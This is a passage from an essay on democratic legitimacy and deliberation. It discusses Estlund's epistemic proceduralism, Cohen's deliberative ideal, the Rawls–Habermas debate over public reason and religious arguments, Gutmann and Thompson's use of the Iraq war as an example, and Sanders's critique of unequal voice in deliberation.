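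Estlund, in *Beyond Fairness and Deliberation*, gives two reasons why they needn't. First, if voters are worse than chance, the theorem works in reverse and the majority is probably wrong. A citizen who is confident that the majority got it wrong has as much reason to suspect that voters are worse than chance as to doubt herself. Second, she may be unable to share a moral judgment even when she has good evidence that it is right. In Estlund's example, you draw one of a thousand cards, each with a moral claim on it, knowing that 999 of the claims are true. Your card says that assisted suicide is sometimes permissible, a question on which you had no firm view. Estlund thinks you could accept that the card is almost certainly right and still not share its judgment, because you don't yet see why. Some people would simply believe the card, but he only needs the weaker point that reasonable citizens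 can refuse to hand over their moral judgment this way.

His own position, epistemic proceduralism, lies between the two. A decision is legitimate if it comes from a fair procedure that, on grounds acceptable to all reasonable citizens, is better at reaching correct decisions than a random choice or any other fair procedure. The losers have to obey because of the procedure's general record, even if they still think this particular decision is wrong. Similarly, a jailer has to release a defendant whom the jury acquits, even if he is sure she did it, but he would have no such duty if the judge had tossed a coin.

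This requires less of voters than Rousseau did. Suppose that in six votes out of ten each voter has a 55 per cent chance of being right, and in the other four only a 35 per cent chance. The average is 47 per cent, worse than a coin toss. But a large electorate will get nearly all of the first six right and nearly all of the other four wrong, so majority rule is right about six times in ten. The losers therefore have some reason to respect the procedure, but can still reasonably think a particular decision is wrong.

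Estlund accepts an odd consequence of his view, that a country could let one randomly chosen citizen decide each question instead of holding a vote. He calls this method Queen for a Day. It is fair, and it is more likely than a coin toss to give the right answer if most citizens are. Epistemic proceduralism gives a reason to prefer voting only if voting produces better results, and Estlund doesn't claim to have proved that it does, since real voters influence one another and often have more than two options. The conditions he suggests for a reliable procedure are also demanding. Citizens must sincerely address questions of justice and judge arguments fairly whoever makes them. They must also share a conception of justice, which is a lot to ask of people who disagree about how to live.

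In *Pure Epistemic Proceduralism*, the political philosopher Fabienne Peter (2008) tries to define legitimacy without an independent standard for judging outcomes. She argues that a decision is legitimate if the process that produced it was fair, both politically and in how people form and exchange beliefs. This avoids a dispute over which outcomes are correct, but Estlund can ask how anyone could recognize a good way of forming beliefs except by its tendency to get things right.

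### Cohen's replies to his critics

In his 1989 essay, Cohen answers the objections that the deliberative ideal is sectarian, incoherent, irrelevant and unjust. The sectarianism objection is that the ideal favours one view of the good life, that of the active citizen. Cohen replies that a political ideal is objectionably sectarian only if its justification depends on such a view. A state might need patriotic citizens to survive even if the case for having that state doesn't appeal to patriotism. Similarly, a deliberative democracy may need many citizens who enjoy politics, but its justification is that equals should settle common questions by reasoning together. This reply meets the objection as Cohen states it, but a citizen who doesn't enjoy politics may still resent schools that train her children to take part in it.

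Riker makes the charge of incoherence. He argues that because majorities can cycle, the voting rules determine the result, so institutions govern the people rather than the people governing themselves. Cohen replies that Riker treats preferences as if they existed before institutions, which then distorted them. On the deliberative view, the preferences that matter are those that people can express in free deliberation, and people need institutions to form them. This is a good reply to the complaint that institutions interfere from outside. Cohen adds that cycles may no longer be a serious problem once people have deliberated, but Ingham's work on sincere judgments suggests that this is only a hope.

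Cohen takes most seriously the charge of irrelevance, which holds that public deliberation requires a citizens' assembly and that a modern state is too large for one. He agrees about the size but doubts that assemblies are especially good at deliberation. A large meeting with an open agenda may produce no reasoning at all, and the people in it may not treat one another as equals. Which institutions work best depends on how people behave in them, and Cohen admits that his own proposal is speculative.

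Cohen proposes strong, publicly funded political parties. Poor people, unlike wealthy people, need an organization to make themselves heard, and it won't serve them if private donors control it. Local groups and single-issue campaigns could also give people a voice, but each brings together a narrow range of interests. An association of hospital patients, for example, will work out what patients want but has little reason to consider what schools would lose if they got it. A party that hopes to govern needs a position on both hospitals and schools, so its members have to argue about the common good. Public funding also expresses a shared commitment to deciding things by deliberation, so Cohen would want it even if private money could support the parties more cheaply.

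The argument about narrow groups is the stronger part of this. A party can cover every issue and still behave like the port council, making a separate promise to each group of voters. Public money also lets the parties in parliament write the rules for their own funding, and they may not be generous to newcomers. Cohen grants that parties may fail to do what he hopes, since politics offers no guarantees. The ideal procedure is little help here because it stipulates that there are no inequalities of power, as Cohen later wrote in a passage quoted on Crooked Timber's *Josh Cohen on Deliberation and Power* (2009).

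### A ban on worship

The remaining objection is that making democracy the basic ideal permits injustice, because a majority could then legitimately abolish anyone's liberties. Cohen replies using free speech as his example. Some democrats defend free speech because voters need information to get what they want, but that defense fails if voters want censorship. Cohen instead argues that people need free speech to work out what they want, so a majority that censors its opponents damages the process that gives its decisions authority. The same argument covers novels and sermons, because they too affect the aims people bring to politics.

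Worship is harder to protect in this way. In a footnote Cohen suggests that people need such liberties to take part in politics without fear that their convictions will put them at risk. But if a majority bans a minority's rites on the ground that they offend God, members of the minority may keep their votes, newspapers and seats in parliament, and be able to campaign against the ban without danger, yet still lose something that matters more to most of them than politics.

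Cohen returned to the problem in "Reflections on Habermas on Democracy" (1999) and reconstructed Habermas's argument that self-government presupposes private liberties. On his reading, the decisive step comes when citizens apply the discourse principle (D) to modern law, which treats people as holders of rights. They then arrive at a right to the greatest equal liberty without needing a separate moral theory to justify it.

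Cohen's complaint that these premises are too thin applies to the ban on worship, which forbids the rites to everyone alike. Habermas would answer that the minority couldn't agree to the ban in rational discourse. But whether people could agree depends on which considerations count as reasons, and (D) places no limit on these. The majority's reason is that God forbids the rites, and they believe that anyone who reasoned well would see its force. To rule out this reason, Habermas needs an account of the reasons citizens may properly use, and Cohen doesn't find one in (D).

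Cohen's alternative starts from reasonable pluralism. *Democracy and Liberty*, first published in 1998, holds that political legitimacy requires the right to use state power to come from the collective decisions of the equal members of the society subject to it. If those members reasonably disagree about religion, they can justify power to one another only with considerations that others could accept without giving up their own reasonable convictions. A majority therefore can't justify banning a minority's rites on the grounds that they offend God, because the minority can't accept that claim. The minority also regards worship as a duty, so even a reason it could accept would have to be very weighty to justify a ban. A rule against open flames in wooden temples might be justified if it applied to theatres as well. On this view, religious liberty is part of democracy itself, whether or not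 worship helps anybody take part in politics.

This protects worship far better than the footnote did, but it requires a stronger premise. Habermas wanted to derive basic rights from the rules of discourse and the nature of law, whereas Cohen assumes from the start that citizens should respect reasonable disagreement about religion. A majority convinced that its opponents are wilfully blind to the truth will reject that assumption.

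The American philosophers Kenneth Baynes and Christopher Zurn have defended Habermas by replying that his idea of legal form is richer than Cohen allows. For Habermas, law regulates only people's behavior, not their motives, and it frees them from having to explain to others how they use their liberties. A state that polices rites because of the beliefs they express comes close to violating the first limit. But the majority can reply that it forbids only the outward act and leaves everyone free to believe as before. The idea of legal form would exclude the ban only if it included the principle that law must leave people room to live by their convictions. Habermas could then protect worship, but he would be relying on a substantive ideal of freedom, much as Cohen relies on reasonable pluralism.

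## Rawls, Gutmann and Thompson: giving reasons to people who disagree

Cohen appealed to reasonable pluralism to rule out religious grounds for banning a minority's rites. Rawls shared this idea and worked out in more detail which reasons citizens may use instead. He called these public reason and kept revising the theory. In a 1998 letter, printed in the expanded edition of *Political Liberalism* (2005), he described *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited* (Rawls 1997) as "by far the best statement" he had written on public reason.

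### From reciprocity to legitimacy

Rawls starts from two features of citizenship. People enter a political society by birth and leave it by death, rather than by choice, and in a democracy they hold ultimate power together as free and equal citizens. When the state makes the driver pay a diesel tax she opposed, her fellow citizens are using power that is partly hers. They owe her a justification, and because reasonable people disagree about religion and philosophy, they can't base it on a creed that only some of them hold.

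Citizens are reasonable, in Rawls's sense, if they are ready to propose fair terms of cooperation and to keep to them even against their own interests, provided others do too. His criterion of reciprocity requires them to think it at least reasonable for others to accept the proposed terms as free and equal citizens, and not because of domination or manipulation. Michael Servetus, whom the Protestant authorities of Geneva burned for heresy in 1553, could understand why the reformer John Calvin wanted him dead, but nobody could expect him to accept Calvin's reasons as an equal.

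Rawls's liberal principle of legitimacy applies this criterion to political power. In the 1997 version, citizens use power properly only if they sincerely believe that the reasons they would give as government officials are sufficient, and reasonably think that other citizens might also reasonably accept those reasons. Kędziora's *Habermas and Rawls on an Epistemic Status of the Principles of Justice* (2019) quotes another formulation, under which power is legitimate when officials follow a constitution whose essentials all reasonable citizens can endorse. Rawls applies the idea both to the constitution and to the laws made under it.

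The driver need only be able to see the case for the tax as a reasonable one for one citizen to make to another, even if barely so and even if it doesn't convince her. This is easier to satisfy than Rousseau's demand that she admit her mistake. But the argument works only for people who already accept reciprocity. Rawls calls the doctrine that the state exists to save souls politically unreasonable, and adds that nothing more need be said within political liberalism. He starts from the equality of citizens and doesn't try to prove it to those who deny it.

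### Whom public reason binds

For Rawls, the duty to give public reasons falls on judges, legislators, other officials, and candidates and their campaign managers, and it is strictest for judges. Churches, universities and newspapers are free to argue as they like. Ordinary citizens should think of themselves as legislators when they vote, and turn against politicians who ignore public reason. Rawls insists that this duty is only moral, because a legal duty would violate freedom of speech.

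He also limited it to constitutional essentials, which include the structure of government, the right to vote and the basic liberties, and matters of basic justice, which include the distribution of income and opportunity. On other questions, citizens may vote according to their wider convictions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Reason*, the American legal scholar Kent Greenawalt doubted that anyone could draw this line, since almost everything a government does affects liberties or resources. The diesel tax looks like ordinary legislation, but villagers without buses can argue that it is a matter of basic justice because they can no longer afford to drive to work. It is also unclear why citizens should owe each other less justification on ordinary questions, since the state enforces those laws too.

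Rawls excludes any justification that depends on a comprehensive doctrine, a view about what matters in life as a whole. Such doctrines can be secular. For example, he excludes appeals to John Stuart Mill's ideal of a person who critically examines her own way of life, because many religious citizens reasonably reject it. He allows appeals to political autonomy, meaning legal independence and an equal share in power. Rawls thinks that neither a philosopher's argument that homosexual relations are degrading nor a preacher's argument that they are sinful helps to decide whether they should be a crime. For him, that depends mainly on whether a ban would infringe the civil rights of equal citizens.

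People can still disagree sharply within these limits. In Virginia in 1784 and 1785, Patrick Henry argued that the state should support Christian teachers because, he said, Christian knowledge restrains vice and keeps the peace. James Madison replied that this didn't require an established church, and he knew that Pennsylvania had prospered without one. Rawls thinks both men argued almost entirely from political values. When such debates deadlock, as they may over abortion, citizens vote for the balance of political values they find most reasonable. The result is legitimate, though it may be wrong. Catholics who lose can keep arguing against a right to abortion, but they may not resist it by force.

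### Religious arguments and the proviso

By 1997 Rawls had made more room for religion. Under his "proviso", people may bring religious or secular doctrines into political debate at any time, as long as somebody in due course gives public reasons sufficient to support the same conclusion.

Suppose a senator wants hospitals to treat anyone who arrives badly injured, with or without insurance. She tells the senate the parable of the Good Samaritan, who helped a stranger whom robbers had left half dead by the road. She doesn't first have to show that the story is true or rational, since Rawls sets no such conditions on religious speech. Later she argues that citizens can't use their freedoms if an untreated injury cripples them. That is a public reason, but it has to support everything she used the parable to support. If her bill also covers foreign tourists, she still has to give a public reason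 for including them.

Rawls thought religious arguments could reduce suspicion between citizens who disagree. In a dispute over public money for church schools, for example, each side may suspect the other of disloyalty to the constitution. Both can ease that suspicion by explaining how their deepest convictions support the constitution.

Rawls left open who must supply the public reasons and when, but his own examples suggest that he was lenient. He wrote that the abolitionists and the civil rights movement satisfied the proviso because their religious doctrines supported basic constitutional values. In a footnote he admitted that he didn't know whether they had seen themselves as satisfying it, but said that they could have. It is easier to be this generous to movements whose causes are now widely accepted than to a preacher running for office today.

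A more serious objection is that the proviso burdens religious citizens more than secular ones. Habermas develops this objection in *Religion in the Public Sphere*, drawing on the philosophers Nicholas Wolterstorff and Paul Weithman. Many devout people believe they *ought* to base their judgments about justice on their faith, so they can't treat it as one source of arguments among several. Some aren't persuaded by secular reasons. If they have to find a second, secular justification, they must separate their political reasoning from their convictions, which secular citizens seldom have to do.

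Rawls had answered earlier versions of this complaint. In an interview with the Catholic magazine Commonweal (1998), he denied that he was making a "veiled argument for secularism" and said that nobody had to renounce the truth as they saw it. He asked his critics how else so many religions could live under one constitution without fighting, as they did in sixteenth-century France. He could also point out that he restricts secular philosophies in the same way. But the same rule can burden some people more than others. A follower of Mill who sets aside her philosophy in public can often keep most of her vocabulary of liberty and rights, while a Baptist who sets aside scripture may need an entirely new argument.

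Habermas would instead let citizens argue in purely religious terms in public debate, but count only secular reasons inside parliaments, courts and ministries. Secular citizens would then share the work of translating between the two and would have to take seriously the possibility that a religious argument contains some truth, which spreads the burden more fairly. But Habermas is stricter than Rawls with legislators. He thinks the president of a parliament should be able to strike religious statements from the minutes, so the senator could tell her parable at a rally but not in the chamber. He also overstates his disagreement with Rawls about public debate, because Rawls never applied public reason to churches and associations. They differ more over voting, where Rawls expects believers to have public reasons of their own and Habermas lets them rely on other people's translations.

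### The exchange of 1995

Habermas and Rawls had already debated in *The Journal of Philosophy* in 1995. Habermas described his criticism of *Political Liberalism* as part of a family dispute, since both were trying to renew Kant's practical philosophy. Kędziora reports that his main political objection was that Rawls gave liberal rights priority over democratic self-government. Rawls justified basic rights by asking what people would choose in the original position. Habermas thought this settled too much before real citizens had begun to deliberate, leaving them to apply and protect principles they could not see as their own work. He also complained that Rawls confused acceptance with justification. A constitution will probably last if every major religion in the country supports it, but that support doesn't prove the constitution is just.

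Rawls replied that Habermas's theory was itself a comprehensive doctrine, because it included a general account of meaning, truth and validity. A Catholic who believes that moral truths hold regardless of what people agree to in discourse can support democracy but can't accept Habermas's reasons for it, so legitimacy shouldn't depend on those reasons. Kędziora answers that Rawls can't avoid philosophy so easily, since the question of whether his principles are true or merely reasonable keeps arising.

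Rawls also denied that Habermas's theory was as procedural as Habermas claimed. A procedure that includes everyone, treats them as equals and forbids coercion already contains values about how people should live together. Cohen had made a similar case against the British philosopher Stuart Hampshire, who thought that people with opposed moralities could agree on fair procedures but not on just results. In *Pluralism and Proceduralism*, Cohen argues that procedural and substantive values go together. If moral disagreement doesn't prevent agreement on democracy, it needn't prevent agreement on religious liberty either. But someone who would deny heretics the right to worship may well deny them the vote, so disagreement about religious liberty can also extend to democracy.

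Rawls seems right about the hidden values, and Habermas's trouble deriving (U) from the rules of argument alone supports him. Habermas's complaint about self-government is harder to settle. By 1997 Rawls held that public reason could draw on a family of liberal conceptions, including Habermas's, which gives citizens much more to decide. Every conception in the family must still give priority to certain basic rights and ensure that people have the means to use them. But citizens don't start from nothing in Habermas's theory either, since he derived five groups of rights prior to any legislation. Habermas later said that he had only gradually understood why Rawls insisted so much on reasonable pluralism.

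### Decisions that stay open

Gutmann and Thompson also build their theory on reciprocity, but they apply it to everyday politics, including health care budgets and organ transplants. Rawls remarked that they seemed to work from a comprehensive doctrine. They might answer that citizens need guidance on such questions whether or not it comes from a purely political theory.

In *Democracy and Disagreement*, Gutmann and Thompson proposed three principles for the process of deliberation. Reciprocity requires citizens to give reasons that others seeking fair terms could accept. Publicity requires them to give those reasons openly, and accountability requires officials to answer to the people their decisions affect, who may include foreigners and future generations. Gutmann and Thompson added principles for the content of decisions. Basic liberty protects people's physical and mental integrity.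 Basic opportunity secures the health care, schooling and income they need for a decent life, and fair opportunity forbids discrimination in the competition for jobs and other scarce goods. A decision that violates these principles is open to criticism even if the parliament that made it deliberated well.

But Gutmann and Thompson regard even these principles as provisional. Citizens may challenge them in later deliberation, as they may challenge a law. Officials must act on the best justification they have, but they must also let people reopen the question. In their 2004 essay *What Deliberative Democracy Means*, Gutmann and Thompson give two reasons for this. Human judgment is fallible, so new evidence may undermine a decision that once looked sound. And people who lose a vote are more likely to accept the result if they have a chance to change it.

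Gutmann and Thompson illustrate their theory with the Iraq war. From October 2002, President George W. Bush's administration argued before Congress, and later at the United Nations, that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction or could soon have them, and that he supported terrorists. Critics agreed that he was a tyrant but doubted that he was an imminent threat, and wanted to exhaust other means first. Most of the arguments used evidence that almost anyone could assess. Bush implied that God was on his side, but he didn't offer a revelation as his reason for war. Some of the evidence was secret. Gutmann and Thompson allow this if the government can justify the secrecy and people can challenge the evidence later.

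After the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, debate continued about whether the decision to go to war had been justified. Because the government had committed itself to particular reasons, critics could test those reasons, and they found them inadequate. Gutmann and Thompson conclude that imperfect deliberation before the war made better deliberation possible afterwards. They add that when a government's main reason turns out to be false, or worse, deceptive, citizens can question the government's respect for them as well as its policy.

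That gain is real, but small compared with the war itself. Nobody could reverse the deaths in Iraq the way Parliament can repeal a diesel tax next year. Gutmann and Thompson acknowledge that some decisions are irreversible and say that reappraisal can still improve later choices. Their argument seems to require more. If losers accept decisions partly because they can undo them, a government about to do something irreversible should have to meet a higher standard beforehand. The principle of accountability also required the administration to justify the war to Iraqis, who had the most to lose and no vote.

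Gutmann and Thompson expect many disagreements to last, so they ask citizens to practise what they call an economy of moral disagreement. Citizens should justify their views in the way that departs least from what their opponents believe, and cooperate where they can. Supporters of the Iraq war could defend it without questioning the patriotism of its critics, and critics could help to rebuild Iraq without conceding that the invasion was right. People who disagree about abortion can also work together for better maternity care.

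In Cohen's ideal procedure, by contrast, participants look for reasons that would persuade everyone, and vote if they fail. Gutmann and Thompson are more interested in how the two sides treat each other when neither will persuade the other. They point out that even perfectly generous people with plenty of everything would disagree about abortion, because it sets the value of life against the value of liberty. Their aim suits such conflicts better than Cohen's does, but it has a drawback that his avoids, because some people can narrow their differences only by understating their complaint. For example, an enslaved man looking for common ground with his owner may have to leave out most of his complaint.

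### Who gets a hearing

Lynn Sanders, an American political scientist, made a broader version of this complaint in "Against Deliberation" (1997). Some people are better than others at presenting their views as calm, general arguments, and listeners take some people more seriously whatever they say. When citizens have to deliberate in this style, those who already have status gain more. Sanders wanted more room for testimony, where people describe their own experience without having to show that it serves a common purpose. Iris Marion Young, an American political philosopher, had argued in 1996 that the usual norms of deliberation come from parliaments, courts and universities, which long excluded women and most of the poor. These norms favour assertive, unemotional speakers. Young proposed adding greeting, rhetoric and storytelling to argument.

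Sanders drew on research about juries. In a 1957 study, Fred Strodtbeck, Rita James and Charles Hawkins formed 49 mock juries from people called for jury service in Chicago and St Louis, and had them listen to recorded trials and reach verdicts. An equal share of the talking on a jury of twelve would be about 8 per cent, but business proprietors averaged about 12 per cent and labourers about 6. Men spoke more than women at every occupational level. Speaking time isn't the same as influence, and the results may not hold beyond American juries of the 1950s. But the jurors had all heard the same trial, and owning a business doesn't obviously make anyone a better judge of a witness.

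Gutmann and Thompson accept that deliberation needs passion as well as calm argument. They cite a 1993 Senate debate about renewing a patent on an emblem showing a Confederate flag. After a first vote went against her, Carol Moseley-Braun, the only Black senator, made an angry speech about slavery and what the flag meant to her, and the Senate reversed itself by 75 votes to 25. This example answers the charge that deliberative democrats must prefer calm speech, but it is less help to people who, unlike Moseley-Braun, have no seat in the Senate.

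In a passage quoted on Crooked Timber, Cohen replies that unequal power is a problem for applying the deliberative ideal but no objection to the ideal itself, which condemns such inequality. He grants that people may not listen to reason until power is roughly balanced. For example, a firm that can move its investment abroad at almost no cost is unlikely to discuss labour standards with its workers as equals. The workers may therefore have to threaten or disrupt the firm before they can deliberate with it. Cohen denies that this turns the later discussion into bargaining. He compares it to needing an espresso to concentrate on a proof, which still doesn't depend on the coffee. One reader of the site objected that fear can bias a political judgment in a way that caffeine can't bias a proof. The criticism is fair, although the workers' threat may only cancel the bias already created by the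 firm's threat to leave.

The reply works best for power that people bring in from outside and use openly. Jurors can't use a threat to move their investments abroad, and a labourer on a jury may talk less without anyone threatening him. If the other jurors discount what he says, they probably believe they are responding to the better argument. Cohen's ideal condemns this too, but it gives them no way to notice it, because the prejudices that affected how they listened would also affect their judgment of whether they had listened fairly. A chairman could call on quieter jurors first or limit speaking time, which would give the labourer more chances to speak but wouldn't ensure that anyone believed him.
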